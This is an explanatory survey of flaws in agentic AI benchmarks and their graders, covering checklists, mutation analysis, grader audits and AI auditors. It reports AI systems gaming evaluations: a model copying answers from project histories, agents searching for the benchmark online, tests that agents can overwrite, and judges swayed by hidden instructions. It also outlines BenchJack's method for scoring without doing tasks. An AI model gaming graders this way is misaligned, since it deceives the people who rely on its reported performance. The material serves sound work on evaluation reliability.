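Another thirteen items cover what authors should publish, including their data and code, an estimate of the effect of flaws they could not remove, and the scores of human experts and of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. The trivial agents' scores would have been enough to reveal the problem in tau-bench.

Estimating the effect of flaws is harder than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues suggest a correction for benchmarks in which a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong. If an agent's measured success rate is $p_0$, they estimate its true rate as

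$$\mu = e + (1 - 2e)\,p_0$$

The example is BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries, with *e* at 11.65%. The formula assumes that every wrong reference answer reverses the grade, so any agent that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. But the agent's answer can be wrong too. An agent that does nothing scores 0% on BIRD, but the formula would give it 11.65%.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, tau-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none met every item on reporting. Besides the problems in tau-bench, they measured new flaws in four others:

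| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Use websites | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and a judging model accepts some empty replies | 1.4–5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Carry out freelance programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without any work |
| KernelBench | Write fast programs for graphics processors | The test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
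| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | The grader relies on live websites that have changed | 28 points too low on browser tasks |

The OSWorld flaw produces false fails, which shows that a benchmark can decay after its release even if nobody touches it. KernelBench shows how a test can run on thousands of random inputs and still check very little. One of its functions takes a list of *n* numbers, applies an operation called softmax, and returns the mean. Softmax turns any list into positive numbers that add up to 1, so

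$$\text{mean}(\text{softmax}(x)) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j}} = \frac{1}{n}$$

whatever the input is. A program that ignores its input and returns 1/*n* would match the reference solution every time. The figure of 31 points comes from extra tests that OpenAI's model o3-mini wrote and the researchers checked by hand. These tests also covered faults that only appear with other input shapes or memory layouts.

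*Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, gives a benchmark one point for each checklist item it meets, but the totals are a poor guide to how much harm the flaws do. The checklist's website lists overall scores of 61.3 for SWE-Lancer and 60.3 for SWE-bench Verified, although an agent can get full marks on SWE-Lancer without doing a single job. Tau-bench gets 100 for task validity, even though the paper uses its do-nothing agent to illustrate a failure of task validity. The assessment deducts points for that flaw under outcome validity instead.

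The checklist did clearly improve CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack web applications with known security holes. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a trace of a certain command in the database log without checking that the command had run. Correcting this lowered the measured success rate by 32.5 points, which appears to be the 33% cut in overestimation that the paper's summary mentions. In trial runs, agents also passed one type of attack suspiciously often because they could reach a server by a route that didn't require the attack. Closing that route lowered success rates by another 10%. Zhu is also CVE-Bench's first author, so the case shows what the checklist can do for people who know a benchmark well, and outsiders using it might find fewer problems.

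### Answers and graders within the agent's reach

Agents could tamper with SWE-Lancer's tests, and on KernelBench an agent's program could read the reference result, which stayed in memory. Agents have exploited such flaws. The developers of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. The people who run an agent can also leak answers by accident. In December 2025 the Princeton team withdrew all results for one tau-bench agent because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

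Wang and colleagues studied past incidents like these and sorted the weaknesses into eight classes. Weak text matching and gaps in the grading logic are cases of checking too little. A third class covers answers shipped with the test. The remaining classes mostly give an agent ways to influence the grader:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The grader executes code that the agent supplies.
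- A judging model follows instructions hidden in the agent's output.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have changed.
- The agent has more permissions than the task requires.

They then built BenchJack, which looks for these weaknesses automatically. It directs a coding agent, in this case Anthropic's Claude Code, to work out how a benchmark grades attempts and to search for weaknesses of each class. The agent then tries to write a demonstration that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The demonstration must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a real attempt.

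Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, MLE-bench, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, WebArena, NetArena and AgentBench. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them, and only AgentBench stayed below 90%. Zhu and colleagues had reported no such vulnerabilities in three of the nine (SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and OSWorld), and MLE-bench had the highest score on their checklist. Trying to cheat a grader seems to uncover weaknesses that people miss when they work through a checklist.

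BenchJack reported 219 weaknesses in total. The demonstrations that raised the score confirm the weaknesses they relied on, but the others may include false alarms. A successful demonstration shows that a score on the benchmark could come from either honest work or cheating, so someone has to read the trajectories to find out which produced it. The published scores can still be accurate, because an exploitable grader can grade honest work correctly.

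### Why a flaw in a shared grader is worse

Most of the weaknesses that BenchJack reported affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. In a benchmark with *N* tasks, a flaw in one task can change an agent's score by at most 100/*N* points, which is 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The 26 tasks with weak tests can together add at most 5.2 points, while a flaw in the program that grades every task can add up to 100.

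Shared flaws are also harder to notice and avoid. The developers who screened SWE-bench judged the issue and tests of one task at a time, and a task can look sound when the fault lies in the software that runs its tests. Discarding flawed tasks doesn't help if the flaw affects every task. An agent that discovers the weakness in one task can use it in the rest, so the errors together inflate its score.

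A shared flaw doesn't always do much harm, however. The faulty log reader that Yu and colleagues repaired had affected 271 tasks but caused only 79 wrong passes across 45 agents. The most dangerous flaws are the ones an agent can control, but this one misread some test results in a way that was random from the agents' point of view, and none of them could influence it.

In principle, one repair to a shared grader protects every task. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a second coding agent repair each benchmark after BenchJack had broken it. The original exploits then almost always failed. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, it often found new exploits, and only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame the design of benchmarks that run the agent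 and the grader in the same place, where a patch can block one route to the grader but can't separate it from the agent.

They continued with the four benchmarks that had responded well: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each benchmark were exploitable. BenchJack found no remaining exploits in WebArena or OSWorld, though a stronger attacker might. Stricter graders may also start to reject correct solutions. The exploit rate does not measure this, so the repaired graders also have to be run on solutions that are known to be correct.

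## Testing a grader with solutions whose correctness is known

The most direct way to check a grader is to run it on attempts already known to be correct or incorrect and see whether it gives the right verdicts. There are five basic checks of this kind.

### Five checks

The simplest check is to confirm that the reference solution passes. If it fails, the environment may be broken, or the tests may contradict the solution. This check usually misses a wrong reference answer, because task authors tend to derive the expected result from the reference solution itself. It also usually misses tests that are too narrow. For example, the reference solution for pylint-4551 contains the function get_annotation, so it passes the test that other correct solutions fail.

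A grader should fail an empty attempt, but tau-bench's grader passes one on refusal tasks. The attempt must also fail for the right reason, because a broken test set-up fails everything. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program games, counts the failure only if it results from the behaviour that was removed from the starting project. Weak tests usually pass this check too. The flipt tests, for example, pass it because they reject code that has no cache at all.

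The grader should also fail near-misses, which are wrong attempts that are almost correct, such as the flipt cache that stores nothing. Near-misses expose weak tests, but only for mistakes the examiner thought of.

A correct solution that differs from the reference should pass. Of the five checks, only this one can expose a test like the one in pylint-4551, and it takes the most work. Adding a harmless step to the reference solution is easy, but the result still contains get_annotation, so someone has to solve the task independently, preferably without seeing the reference solution.

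Finally, grading the same attempt several times should give the same verdict. Repeated grading catches tests that depend on timing and model judges that give inconsistent verdicts, but it doesn't catch a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tried eight executable checks on graders with seven kinds of planted flaw, and the checks caught every kind.

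### Mutation analysis

Software developers can produce near-misses automatically with mutation analysis. A program makes one small change to correct code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass.

Suppose a car park charges 2 euros per hour, up to a maximum of 20 euros. The correct code computes fee = 2 * hours, then sets fee = 20 if fee > 20. One test checks that 3 hours cost 6 euros, and the other checks that 15 hours cost 20 euros.

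| Change to the code | Fee for 3 hours | Fee for 15 hours | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 * hours becomes 3 * hours | 9 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 * hours becomes 2 + hours | 5 | 17 | Yes |
| fee > 20 becomes fee < 20 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| fee = 20 becomes fee = 21 | 6 | 21 | Yes |
| fee > 20 becomes fee > 25 | 6 | 20 | No |
| fee > 20 becomes fee >= 20 | 6 | 20 | No |

The mutant with fee > 25 is wrong, because it charges 24 euros for 12 hours. It survives because neither test covers a stay of that length, and a third test for 12 hours would kill it. The mutant with fee >= 20 behaves differently from the original only when the fee is exactly 20, and then it replaces 20 with 20. It is a correct program that happens to look different, so no test can kill it and the tests are right to accept it. Such a mutant is called equivalent, and it should not count against the tests. The mutation score therefore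 leaves equivalent mutants out:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

In the example, the score is 4/(6 − 1) = 0.80, and the third test would raise it to 1. Without subtracting the 1, the score would be 0.67 with two tests and could never rise above 0.83.

In practice people often skip the subtraction because no procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, as *Sentinel* (2021) explains. The resulting error can be large, since *Mutation Analysis* (2022) reports that 10% to 40% of mutants may be equivalent, depending on the program.

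*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem et al., 2026) applied mutation analysis to 185 short Python tasks. The tasks are not agentic, since the model only writes a piece of code and gets one chance to repair it, but the graders are ordinary tests like those in SWE-bench. The tests killed 3,311 of 4,008 mutants, a score of 0.826. The study did not look for equivalent mutants, so the true score is probably higher. If 10% of the mutants were equivalent, it would be about 0.92. However, the benchmark shows roughly half of the tests to the model and grades only with the other half, which scores 0.748 on the same mutants.

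A bad grader can get a high mutation score. One that rejects every solution kills every mutant, and tests that are too narrow can also score well because they fail solutions over changes that don't matter. Because the mutants are altered copies of the reference solution, the score also can't show whether the reference solution is wrong or the instruction leaves something out.

Ordinary mutants contain small coding errors, but agents often misread or skip a whole requirement. In *LoLBench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore based their mutants on the task instruction. For example, they removed a requested capability from the reference solution or changed a required value. They then wrote new tests for any wrong solution that the original tests had accepted.

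### An audit before release

Siddeeq and colleagues also asked a team member who had not written the tasks to try to break them. This reviewer looked for errors in the reference solutions and for requirements missing from the descriptions, and had to reproduce every counterexample before recording it. The detailed records cover the first 138 draft tasks, of which 87 (63%) had at least one flaw. In 59 tasks the reviewer got a wrong solution past the tests, in 28 the tests required something the description didn't mention, and in 7 the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. The 87 also include a few tasks with problems that need not affect any grade, such as being too similar to another task.

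The reviewer thought that the tests of 111 tasks needed revision or rejection, but gave only 59 demonstrations of a wrong solution passing a task's tests. Audits of the same tasks can therefore produce very different figures depending on whether they count opinions or demonstrations.

The team dropped three tasks and repaired the rest, then regraded 1,890 stored programs with the old and new tests. The verdict changed for 170 programs (9.0%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, the average score only rose from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst model nearly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points, so a stable average after an audit doesn't show that the flaws were harmless.

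### The five gates in Veritas

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how well AI systems write graders by comparing the AI-written graders with each benchmark's official grader. So they first had to find out where the official verdicts were reliable.

They built a set of test attempts for each task. If the reference solution was a list of actions or a patch, they removed a step or shifted a value slightly to get a near-miss, and added something harmless, such as an extra request that only reads data, to get a correct variant. If it was a script, they cut the script short or damaged one of its output files, for instance by multiplying a number by 1.1 or deleting a record. The attempts then had to pass up to five gates:

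1. The official grader accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some attempts and rejects others, so it isn't giving everything the same verdict.
3. If the researchers delete one of the grader's checks, at least one attempt exposes the deletion.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the attempt or the grader is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

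The third gate mainly tests the attempts. If nobody would notice that a check had disappeared, the attempts were not exercising it.

The fourth gate deals with equivalent mutants, which are altered attempts that are still correct. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered attempts, but only 10 of the 44 violated a requirement of the task. The other 34 were still correct, often because the cut had removed only a line that prints a message. On TB-Science, a set of scientific command-line tasks, only 5 of 46 accepted attempts were wrong. Without the manual review, the count of false passes would have been more than four times the true number on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and more than nine times on TB-Science.

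Zhang and colleagues ran all five gates on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only the first, second and fourth on the two command-line benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, 138 of 140 tasks passed, and the other two got inconsistent verdicts. This result overstates the quality of the tests, because the only near-miss tried was the reference patch with one line missing. Yu and colleagues used patches from real agents, whose mistakes are more varied. At the rate they found, about seven in a typical sample of 138 tasks would have weak tests.

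### Flaws in official graders

The audit covered six benchmarks, and what counted as a flaw was different in almost every one:

| Benchmark | Flawed tasks | What counted as a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 (33%) | The grader accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 57 of 146 (39%) | The grader accepted a near-miss (33 tasks), or an empty attempt passed the database comparison (24 tasks) |
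| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 (34%) | The reference patch got full marks with one block of edits missing |
| MCP-Atlas | 72 of 500 (14%) | The judging model changed its verdict on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 66 (9%) | The tests accepted a damaged result that a reviewer found to violate a requirement |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 3 of 70 (4%) | The same as for Terminal-Bench |

These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the benchmarks. The two lowest are too low even by their own criterion, because many of the tasks were never tested. On Terminal-Bench, the reference solution failed, gave no verdict or could not run in the researchers' set-up for 33 of the 66 tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their own environment and exclude those tasks. Among the tasks they could test, the rate is 6 of 33 (18%) on Terminal-Bench and 3 of 39 (8%) on TB-Science. The rates also come from different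 kinds of test. Zhang and colleagues damaged the output files in generic ways, while on Agents' Last Exam an AI auditor read each grader's code and aimed at its weak points.

The τ²-bench result suggests that the makers' repairs did not fix the problem of empty responses. The audit cites the March 2026 release, and an empty attempt still gets full marks on 23 airline tasks. On the 33 tasks where the grader rejects an empty attempt but accepts at least one near-miss, it rejects only 53% of near-misses on average, so an agent that skips a required step on one of these tasks has a roughly even chance of passing. The grader accepted every correct variant, but the variants only added harmless steps to the reference solution, so this is weak evidence that it accepts other ways of completing a task.

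In their count for DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues assume that any patch with a missing block is incomplete, but a block may contain documentation or tidying that the instruction didn't require. When they removed single lines, patches with a missing line passed on 50 tasks, and on at least 18 of these the line was only a comment or documentation. Whole blocks are less likely to be trivial, but some of the 36 cases may still be harmless.

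MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use outside tools, and a single model judges the answers to all 500 tasks. The 72 changed verdicts therefore all come from one judge, which is unreliable even at the setting that should make its output least random. The judge also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

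For Agents' Last Exam, the AI auditor reported 723 possible flaws, and 158 remained after a second AI system tried to refute each one. Zhang and colleagues ran counterexamples for 70 of these, confirming 36 and refuting 2. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in their set-up. The 27 flawed tasks are those with at least one confirmed flaw. Including tasks with only unconfirmed possible flaws would bring the total to 62. Some of the confirmed flaws are serious. For example, the grader for a task that loads customers' transactions into a database compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer".

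Of the 158 surviving findings, 91 were cases where the grader was too lenient and 29 were cases where it was too strict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that official graders mostly err towards leniency. The reviews of SWE-bench tasks suggested the opposite, partly because of how OpenAI chose the tasks for its 2026 audit. The methods in *Veritas* may be biased towards finding leniency, since it is much easier to damage a reference solution than to write a correct one that is truly different.

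### Faults that remain after the checks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much checks like these can miss. The researchers had AI models generate 467 tasks in which an agent makes a series of requests to a web service, for example to renew an expired login and then fetch a measurement. Before a task entered the benchmark, its grader had to fail an empty attempt, pass the reference solution, and return a fail when the researchers corrupted the evidence that each of its checks relied on. A model then had to solve the task in at least three of ten attempts.

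A reviewer who tried to cheat the finished grader still found six faults. Two were false fails. In one, the grader accepted only status code 200 ("OK"), although the service correctly returned 201 ("created"). The other four were false passes. In one, the agent was supposed to add up results from many pages, but a summary page also showed the total. Corrupting the evidence could not reveal this shortcut, because an agent that takes it still ends up with the right number. Wan and colleagues repaired all six faults and confirmed each repair by running both the exploit and a correct solution. There may be more faults, because only one reviewer tried to cheat the grader, and only once.

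The benchmark also joins short tasks into chains of up to 20 steps. On 18 of the 226 chains, all 19 models tested failed all five attempts. The reference solution passes all 18, so some sequence of requests does satisfy the grader. But the instruction for a chain is a single condensed goal, and on these 18 the grader checks intermediate steps that the goal doesn't mention.

Wan and colleagues leave open whether this gap or plain difficulty is to blame. They also calculate how little the failures prove by themselves. If each model has the same chance *p* of passing a chain at least once in five attempts, all *n* models fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* for which this is still at least 5% is

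$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 14.6% for 19 models. Many of the models come from the same developers, though, and may fail for the same reasons. With about seven independent groups of models, the limit rises to 34.8%.

An underspecified instruction is the likelier explanation because steps are missing from it, but a chain is also harder when its grader checks more steps. One way to test this is to add the missing steps to the instruction and run the models again, as Dan and colleagues did with the vuls task.

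### Graders written by AI systems

Writing graders by hand is slow, so developers would like AI systems to do it. Zhang and colleagues gave AI systems the instruction and the starting environment of a task, but no reference solution or official tests, and asked for a grader. They ran each one on the attempts that had come through the gates and measured its agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa:

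$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which the two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes an attempt. If 30% of attempts are correct, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the official one 70% of the time. But $p_e$ is also 70%, so kappa is 0. A missing verdict, for example from a grader that crashes, counts as wrong.

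Researchers compared seven ordinary coding agents with their own system, Veritas, all using the language model GLM-5.2. Veritas adds a list of the evidence the grader will be able to see, a library of rules for fields such as airline bookings, and nine principles for writing graders.

| Benchmark | Seven ordinary agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
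| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas's lead over the best ordinary agent is uncertain. The lead is 0.06 on τ²-bench, but two runs of Claude Code differed by 0.08. Zhang and colleagues also designed Veritas using the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table. When they switched the model to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could compare the two by kappa. The table does clearly show that even the best AI-written graders often disagreed with the official ones on command-line tasks.

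On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's graders misjudged correct solutions more often than wrong ones. They rejected 97% of empty attempts and 89% of the other wrong ones, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Only seven verdicts were missing in total, so the graders must have rejected at least 11 of the 33 reference solutions.

Some of these rejections happen because the AI system guesses at facts it doesn't have. In one τ²-bench task, a silver member books a basic economy ticket and asks to use her full baggage allowance, which is one free bag. Claude Code could not see the airline's policy. It found that no basic economy booking in the database included a bag, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a grader that rejected the correct booking.

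Each added check makes a grader more likely to reject a correct solution, because the solution has to pass all of them. If each check had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a correct solution, ten checks would let only about 60% of correct solutions through. One of Veritas's principles is to use the loosest comparison that still separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. Without its writing principles, Veritas wrote more checks on τ²-bench and rejected more correct attempts, and its kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

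*VerifierBench* (2026) found the same tendency in all 36 configurations it tested. Most of the false fails in the records it analysed came from graders that rejected every attempt at a task, right or wrong, which a single independent correct solution would have exposed. The AI systems had often tested these graders, but only with solutions that met the graders' unjustified checks, or without confirming that the graders accepted any solution.

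For *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six AI systems detailed specifications of 165 programs and asked for complete sets of tests. On average, 88% of the tests accepted the reference program, but even the best system, Claude Opus 5, caught only 55.5% of the mutants, which are versions of the program that each break a single requirement. These results look like the opposite problem because the specifications described every tested behaviour, which left less to guess, and a single broken requirement is much harder to catch than an empty attempt.

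But the tests were also too strict to serve as a grader. The reference program failed about 4% of Claude Opus 5's tests. A grader normally requires a program to pass every test, so one made from a typical set of 100 tests would reject the correct program. Egashira and colleagues removed the tests that the reference program failed before they calculated the mutation score, which they could do only because they already had a correct program.

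## How AI systems audit benchmark tasks

An AI auditor can look for flaws in a task by reading its files, running code in its environment, reading the trajectories of past attempts, and analyzing patterns in many models' scores.

An auditor can often tell that two parts of a task contradict each other just by reading the files, as with the ScienceAgentBench instruction that names the wrong data file. *AgentSuite*, a 2026 conference paper, focuses on such contradictions. Its auditing pipeline, COBA, looks for mismatches between connected parts of a task, such as the user's request and the agent's tools.

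Other flaws show up only when a task is run. Wang and colleagues, who built an auditor called Auto Benchmark Audit, list a Terminal-Bench task that depends on an online protein database. The database's notation for part of a protein changed, which broke the reference solution although nobody had touched the task's files. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines whether tools' output matches what they do. In MedAgentBench, where agents work with clinical records, a tool returns a message that the agent's change to a record "executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The maintainers had documented this, but the agent doesn't see the documentation, and the grader relies on the tool's message.

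*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a pipeline that replays the graders of τ-bench and two other benchmarks without calling a language model.

Trajectories show how an agent reached its result. Kapoor et al. (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to inspect agents' logs and found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, which the final answers alone would not reveal.

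### BenchGuard

Tu and colleagues released their auditor, BenchGuard, in April 2026 and used it for the audits of ScienceAgentBench and BIXBench. For each task, a program collects the text of the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings, and sends it to a language model in a single request. The code has line numbers so that the model can cite them. The model can't open more files or run anything, but a few programmed checks run alongside it.

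The request takes the model through six phases:

1. Work out what output the instruction asks for and how to compute it.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instruction.
3. Trace the grader and ask whether it checks what the instruction requests and accepts every valid format.
4. Look for gaps in the instruction, leaving out details that an agent could find in the data.
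5. Look for problems in the environment, such as missing software.
6. Merge duplicates, split findings that combine several problems, and write the report.

The second to fifth phases produce only notes, so the model can compare its concerns before it reports any of them. It assigns each finding to one of four categories and fourteen subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong logic or method; wrong handling of data; wrong output format |
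| Grader | Penalises valid alternatives; checks something other than what the instruction asks for; doesn't handle every valid output format; wrong numerical tolerance; ignores randomness in results |
| Instruction | Omits essential information; contradicts itself or another part of the task; asks for something impossible |
| Environment | Missing or conflicting software; wrong file paths; needs a network, a service or more time than the agent has |

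Most of the grader subcategories describe ways to reject correct work. Weak tests fit the list only if the model classifies them as a mismatch with the instruction or as a loose tolerance. No subcategory covers answers the agent can look up or tests it can change. An auditor using this list will probably report too few false passes.

The one-fix test prevents the model from reporting the same flaw twice. In the ScienceAgentBench task about drugs, the model might note in the third phase that the grader checks for drug names, and in the fourth that the instruction requires SMILES strings. Fixing either problem would remove the other, so the model should report a single finding. The split test prevents the model from combining separate flaws into one finding. In the BIXBench task that misclassifies the gene FAM138A, the instruction also doesn't specify how to correct for differences between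 batches of samples. These are separate flaws because reclassifying the gene would not fix that omission.

Both tests work only within one request. BenchGuard audits each task separately, so if a fault in a shared grader affects 100 tasks, it may report that fault 100 times. Tu and colleagues also pooled five models' findings on 50 BIXBench tasks without merging duplicates, for a total of 383.

The model rates each finding's severity and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. BenchGuard labels a finding "confirmed" at 0.8 or above, "likely" from 0.55 and "possible" from 0.3, and drops anything lower. The label "confirmed" is misleading, since nobody has checked the finding at that point. Tu and colleagues warn that the scores are not calibrated, so findings scored 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

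The request also bases the labels on the type of evidence. A finding should get the top label if a specific line of code contradicts a specific statement, and the lowest label if a subject expert would have to verify it. A serious scientific error can therefore get a lower label than a trivial contradiction.

Audit findings depend heavily on which model does the audit. On the same 50 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 43 findings and Gemini 3.0 Flash reported 114. GPT-5.4 reported seven cases in which a judging model penalised valid alternatives, and the other four models reported none.

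### Auto Benchmark Audit

Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), from May 2026, uses agents that can investigate, whereas BenchGuard makes a single request. BenchJack, by Wang and colleagues, comes from a different team.

The first agent, the evidence collector, downloads the benchmark's code, data and paper. Benchmarks store their tasks in different ways. Terminal-Bench, for example, has a folder for each task, while SWE-bench packs its tasks into data files. The collector works out the format, then writes and runs a script that produces a standard record for every task. The record contains the instruction, the reference answer, the locations of the other files and notes on how the grading works. These standard records allowed Wang and colleagues to audit 168 benchmarks with the same procedure, but an error by the collector can distort the audit of every task it affects.

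The second agent, the auditor, starts a new session for each task. It is Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7, and it can open files, search them and run commands. Its instructions require it to read a file before making a claim about it. Each finding contains:

- a category, which is instruction, environment or evaluation
- a severity
- the files that support the finding
- an explanation of the flaw and why it matters
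- a suggested fix.

In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the agent must install Windows 3.11 on a virtual machine and provide a way for other programs to send it keystrokes. The test tries only one connection, at /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock, which the instruction never mentions. ABA rated this a major flaw in the instruction and suggested either stating the location or making the test look for any working connection.

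The severity scale runs from 0 to 2. A 2 means the instruction leaves out something that even an expert could not infer, or the tests check something other than what it asks for. A 1 means a competent developer could work out the requirement with some effort, perhaps from documentation, but others might reasonably interpret it in a way that the tests reject. A 0 means there is no flaw. Hard tasks with clear instructions get a 0, and so do tasks with vague instructions if the approach is standard in the field.

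In static mode, ABA rated 25.7% of 34,285 tasks at severity 2. Many of these tasks are ordinary exam questions, and people have reviewed only a small sample of the findings, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of agentic tasks that are broken.

To decide whether the agent or the task is at fault for a failure, the auditor asks whether a competent developer could reliably pass the tests using only the instruction, the files provided and standard knowledge of the field. The agent is at fault if it overlooked a clear requirement or made an ordinary programming mistake. The task is at fault if the agent had to guess, or if competent readers could interpret the instruction differently and the tests accept only one interpretation. As a further check, the auditor imagines giving the instruction to five competent developers and considers the task flawed if the tests would reject most of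 their solutions.

Suppose an agent has to add up a shop's sales by region and list the totals from largest to smallest. The data include refunds as negative amounts, but the hidden test expects totals that ignore them. The agent subtracts the refunds and lists the regions alphabetically.

The wrong order is the agent's error, because the instruction is clear about the order. The unclear treatment of refunds is a flaw in the task, because competent developers might disagree about whether to subtract them, and nothing in the instruction or the data settles the question. The auditor should report this flaw with a severity of 2, even though the agent would have failed anyway. If a document supplied with the data explained that the shop ignores refunds when reporting sales, a careful developer could find the rule, and the severity would fall to 1 or 0.

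In the check with five developers, the auditor imagines their solutions when it already knows the tests and the reference solution, so it may suffer from the curse of knowledge, like human reviewers. A task can also pass the check even if its tests reject one correct solution in five, although such a task is invalid by Dan and colleagues' criterion. And the check can't expose weak tests, since all five developers would pass them. ABA's instructions mention tests that accept wrong solutions, but nearly all their examples are of correct work that fails.

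### Static and trajectory audits

In static mode, ABA's auditor sees only the task. In trajectory mode, it also sees an agent's log and final output, along with the test results. The log can show whether the agent failed because it forgot a requirement or because it had to choose between two readings of the task and chose the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues ran both modes on eight benchmarks. The share of tasks in which trajectory mode found major flaws was on average 8.5 percentage points higher than the share for static mode. Static mode rated only about 53% of trajectory mode's major flaws as major, ranging from 29% to 63% across benchmarks. It therefore missed or downgraded nearly half of them, though Wang and colleagues take the overlap as support for static mode. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because two audits in the same mode would probably differ too.

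An auditor shown that an agent failed might be too quick to attribute the failure to a flaw in the task. To test for this, Wang and colleagues looked at tasks that the agent had passed. On most of the benchmarks, trajectory mode reported major flaws in these tasks about as often as static mode, or more often. This makes it unlikely that trajectory mode's extra findings come only from wrongly attributing failures to the task, but it doesn't show that the findings are correct.

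BenchGuard can also add an agent's program to the request, with a warning to the model not to assume that the program is right. Adding the agent's work helped more on ScienceAgentBench, where the model saw complete programs, than on BIXBench, where it saw only summaries of what the agents had done.

### Patterns in scores

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use statistics to flag questions that may be faulty before anyone reads them. They assume that a model's average score adequately summarizes its performance, which implies that all the questions measure a single underlying ability. If so, certain statistics for each question should fall within a predictable range, and a question with statistics outside that range is more likely to be faulty. Experts then review the flagged questions, and a language model can screen them first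 to save the experts time.

A simple statistic of this kind is the correlation between passing one task and scoring well on the others. Here is an invented example with five models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the other tasks | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% | |
| Task A | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0.87 |
| Task B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | −0.87 |

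If the best models unexpectedly fail a task, the task itself may be flawed. Its instruction may contradict its grader, so that agents that follow the instruction carefully fail, or its reference answer may be a common mistake that only the better models avoid.

Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method flagged were faulty. This figure doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed.

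Some serious flaws leave no pattern in the results. None of the agents passed the original vuls task, so its results don't vary and can't correlate with anything. The same is true of a task whose tests are so weak that every model passes.

Sound tasks can also look suspicious if they measure a different ability from the rest of the benchmark. Tau-bench's refusal tasks, for example, can favour agents that rarely complete anything. The method needs results from many models, which a new benchmark doesn't have yet.

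### A second AI system as refuter

AI auditors report many flaws that aren't real, and experts have to sort through them. A second AI system can reduce this work by trying to refute each finding, for example by searching the task's instruction for a detail the auditor reported missing.

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the findings are real, and the refuter keeps a share $a$ of the real ones and a share $b$ of the false ones. The precision afterwards is

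$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}$$

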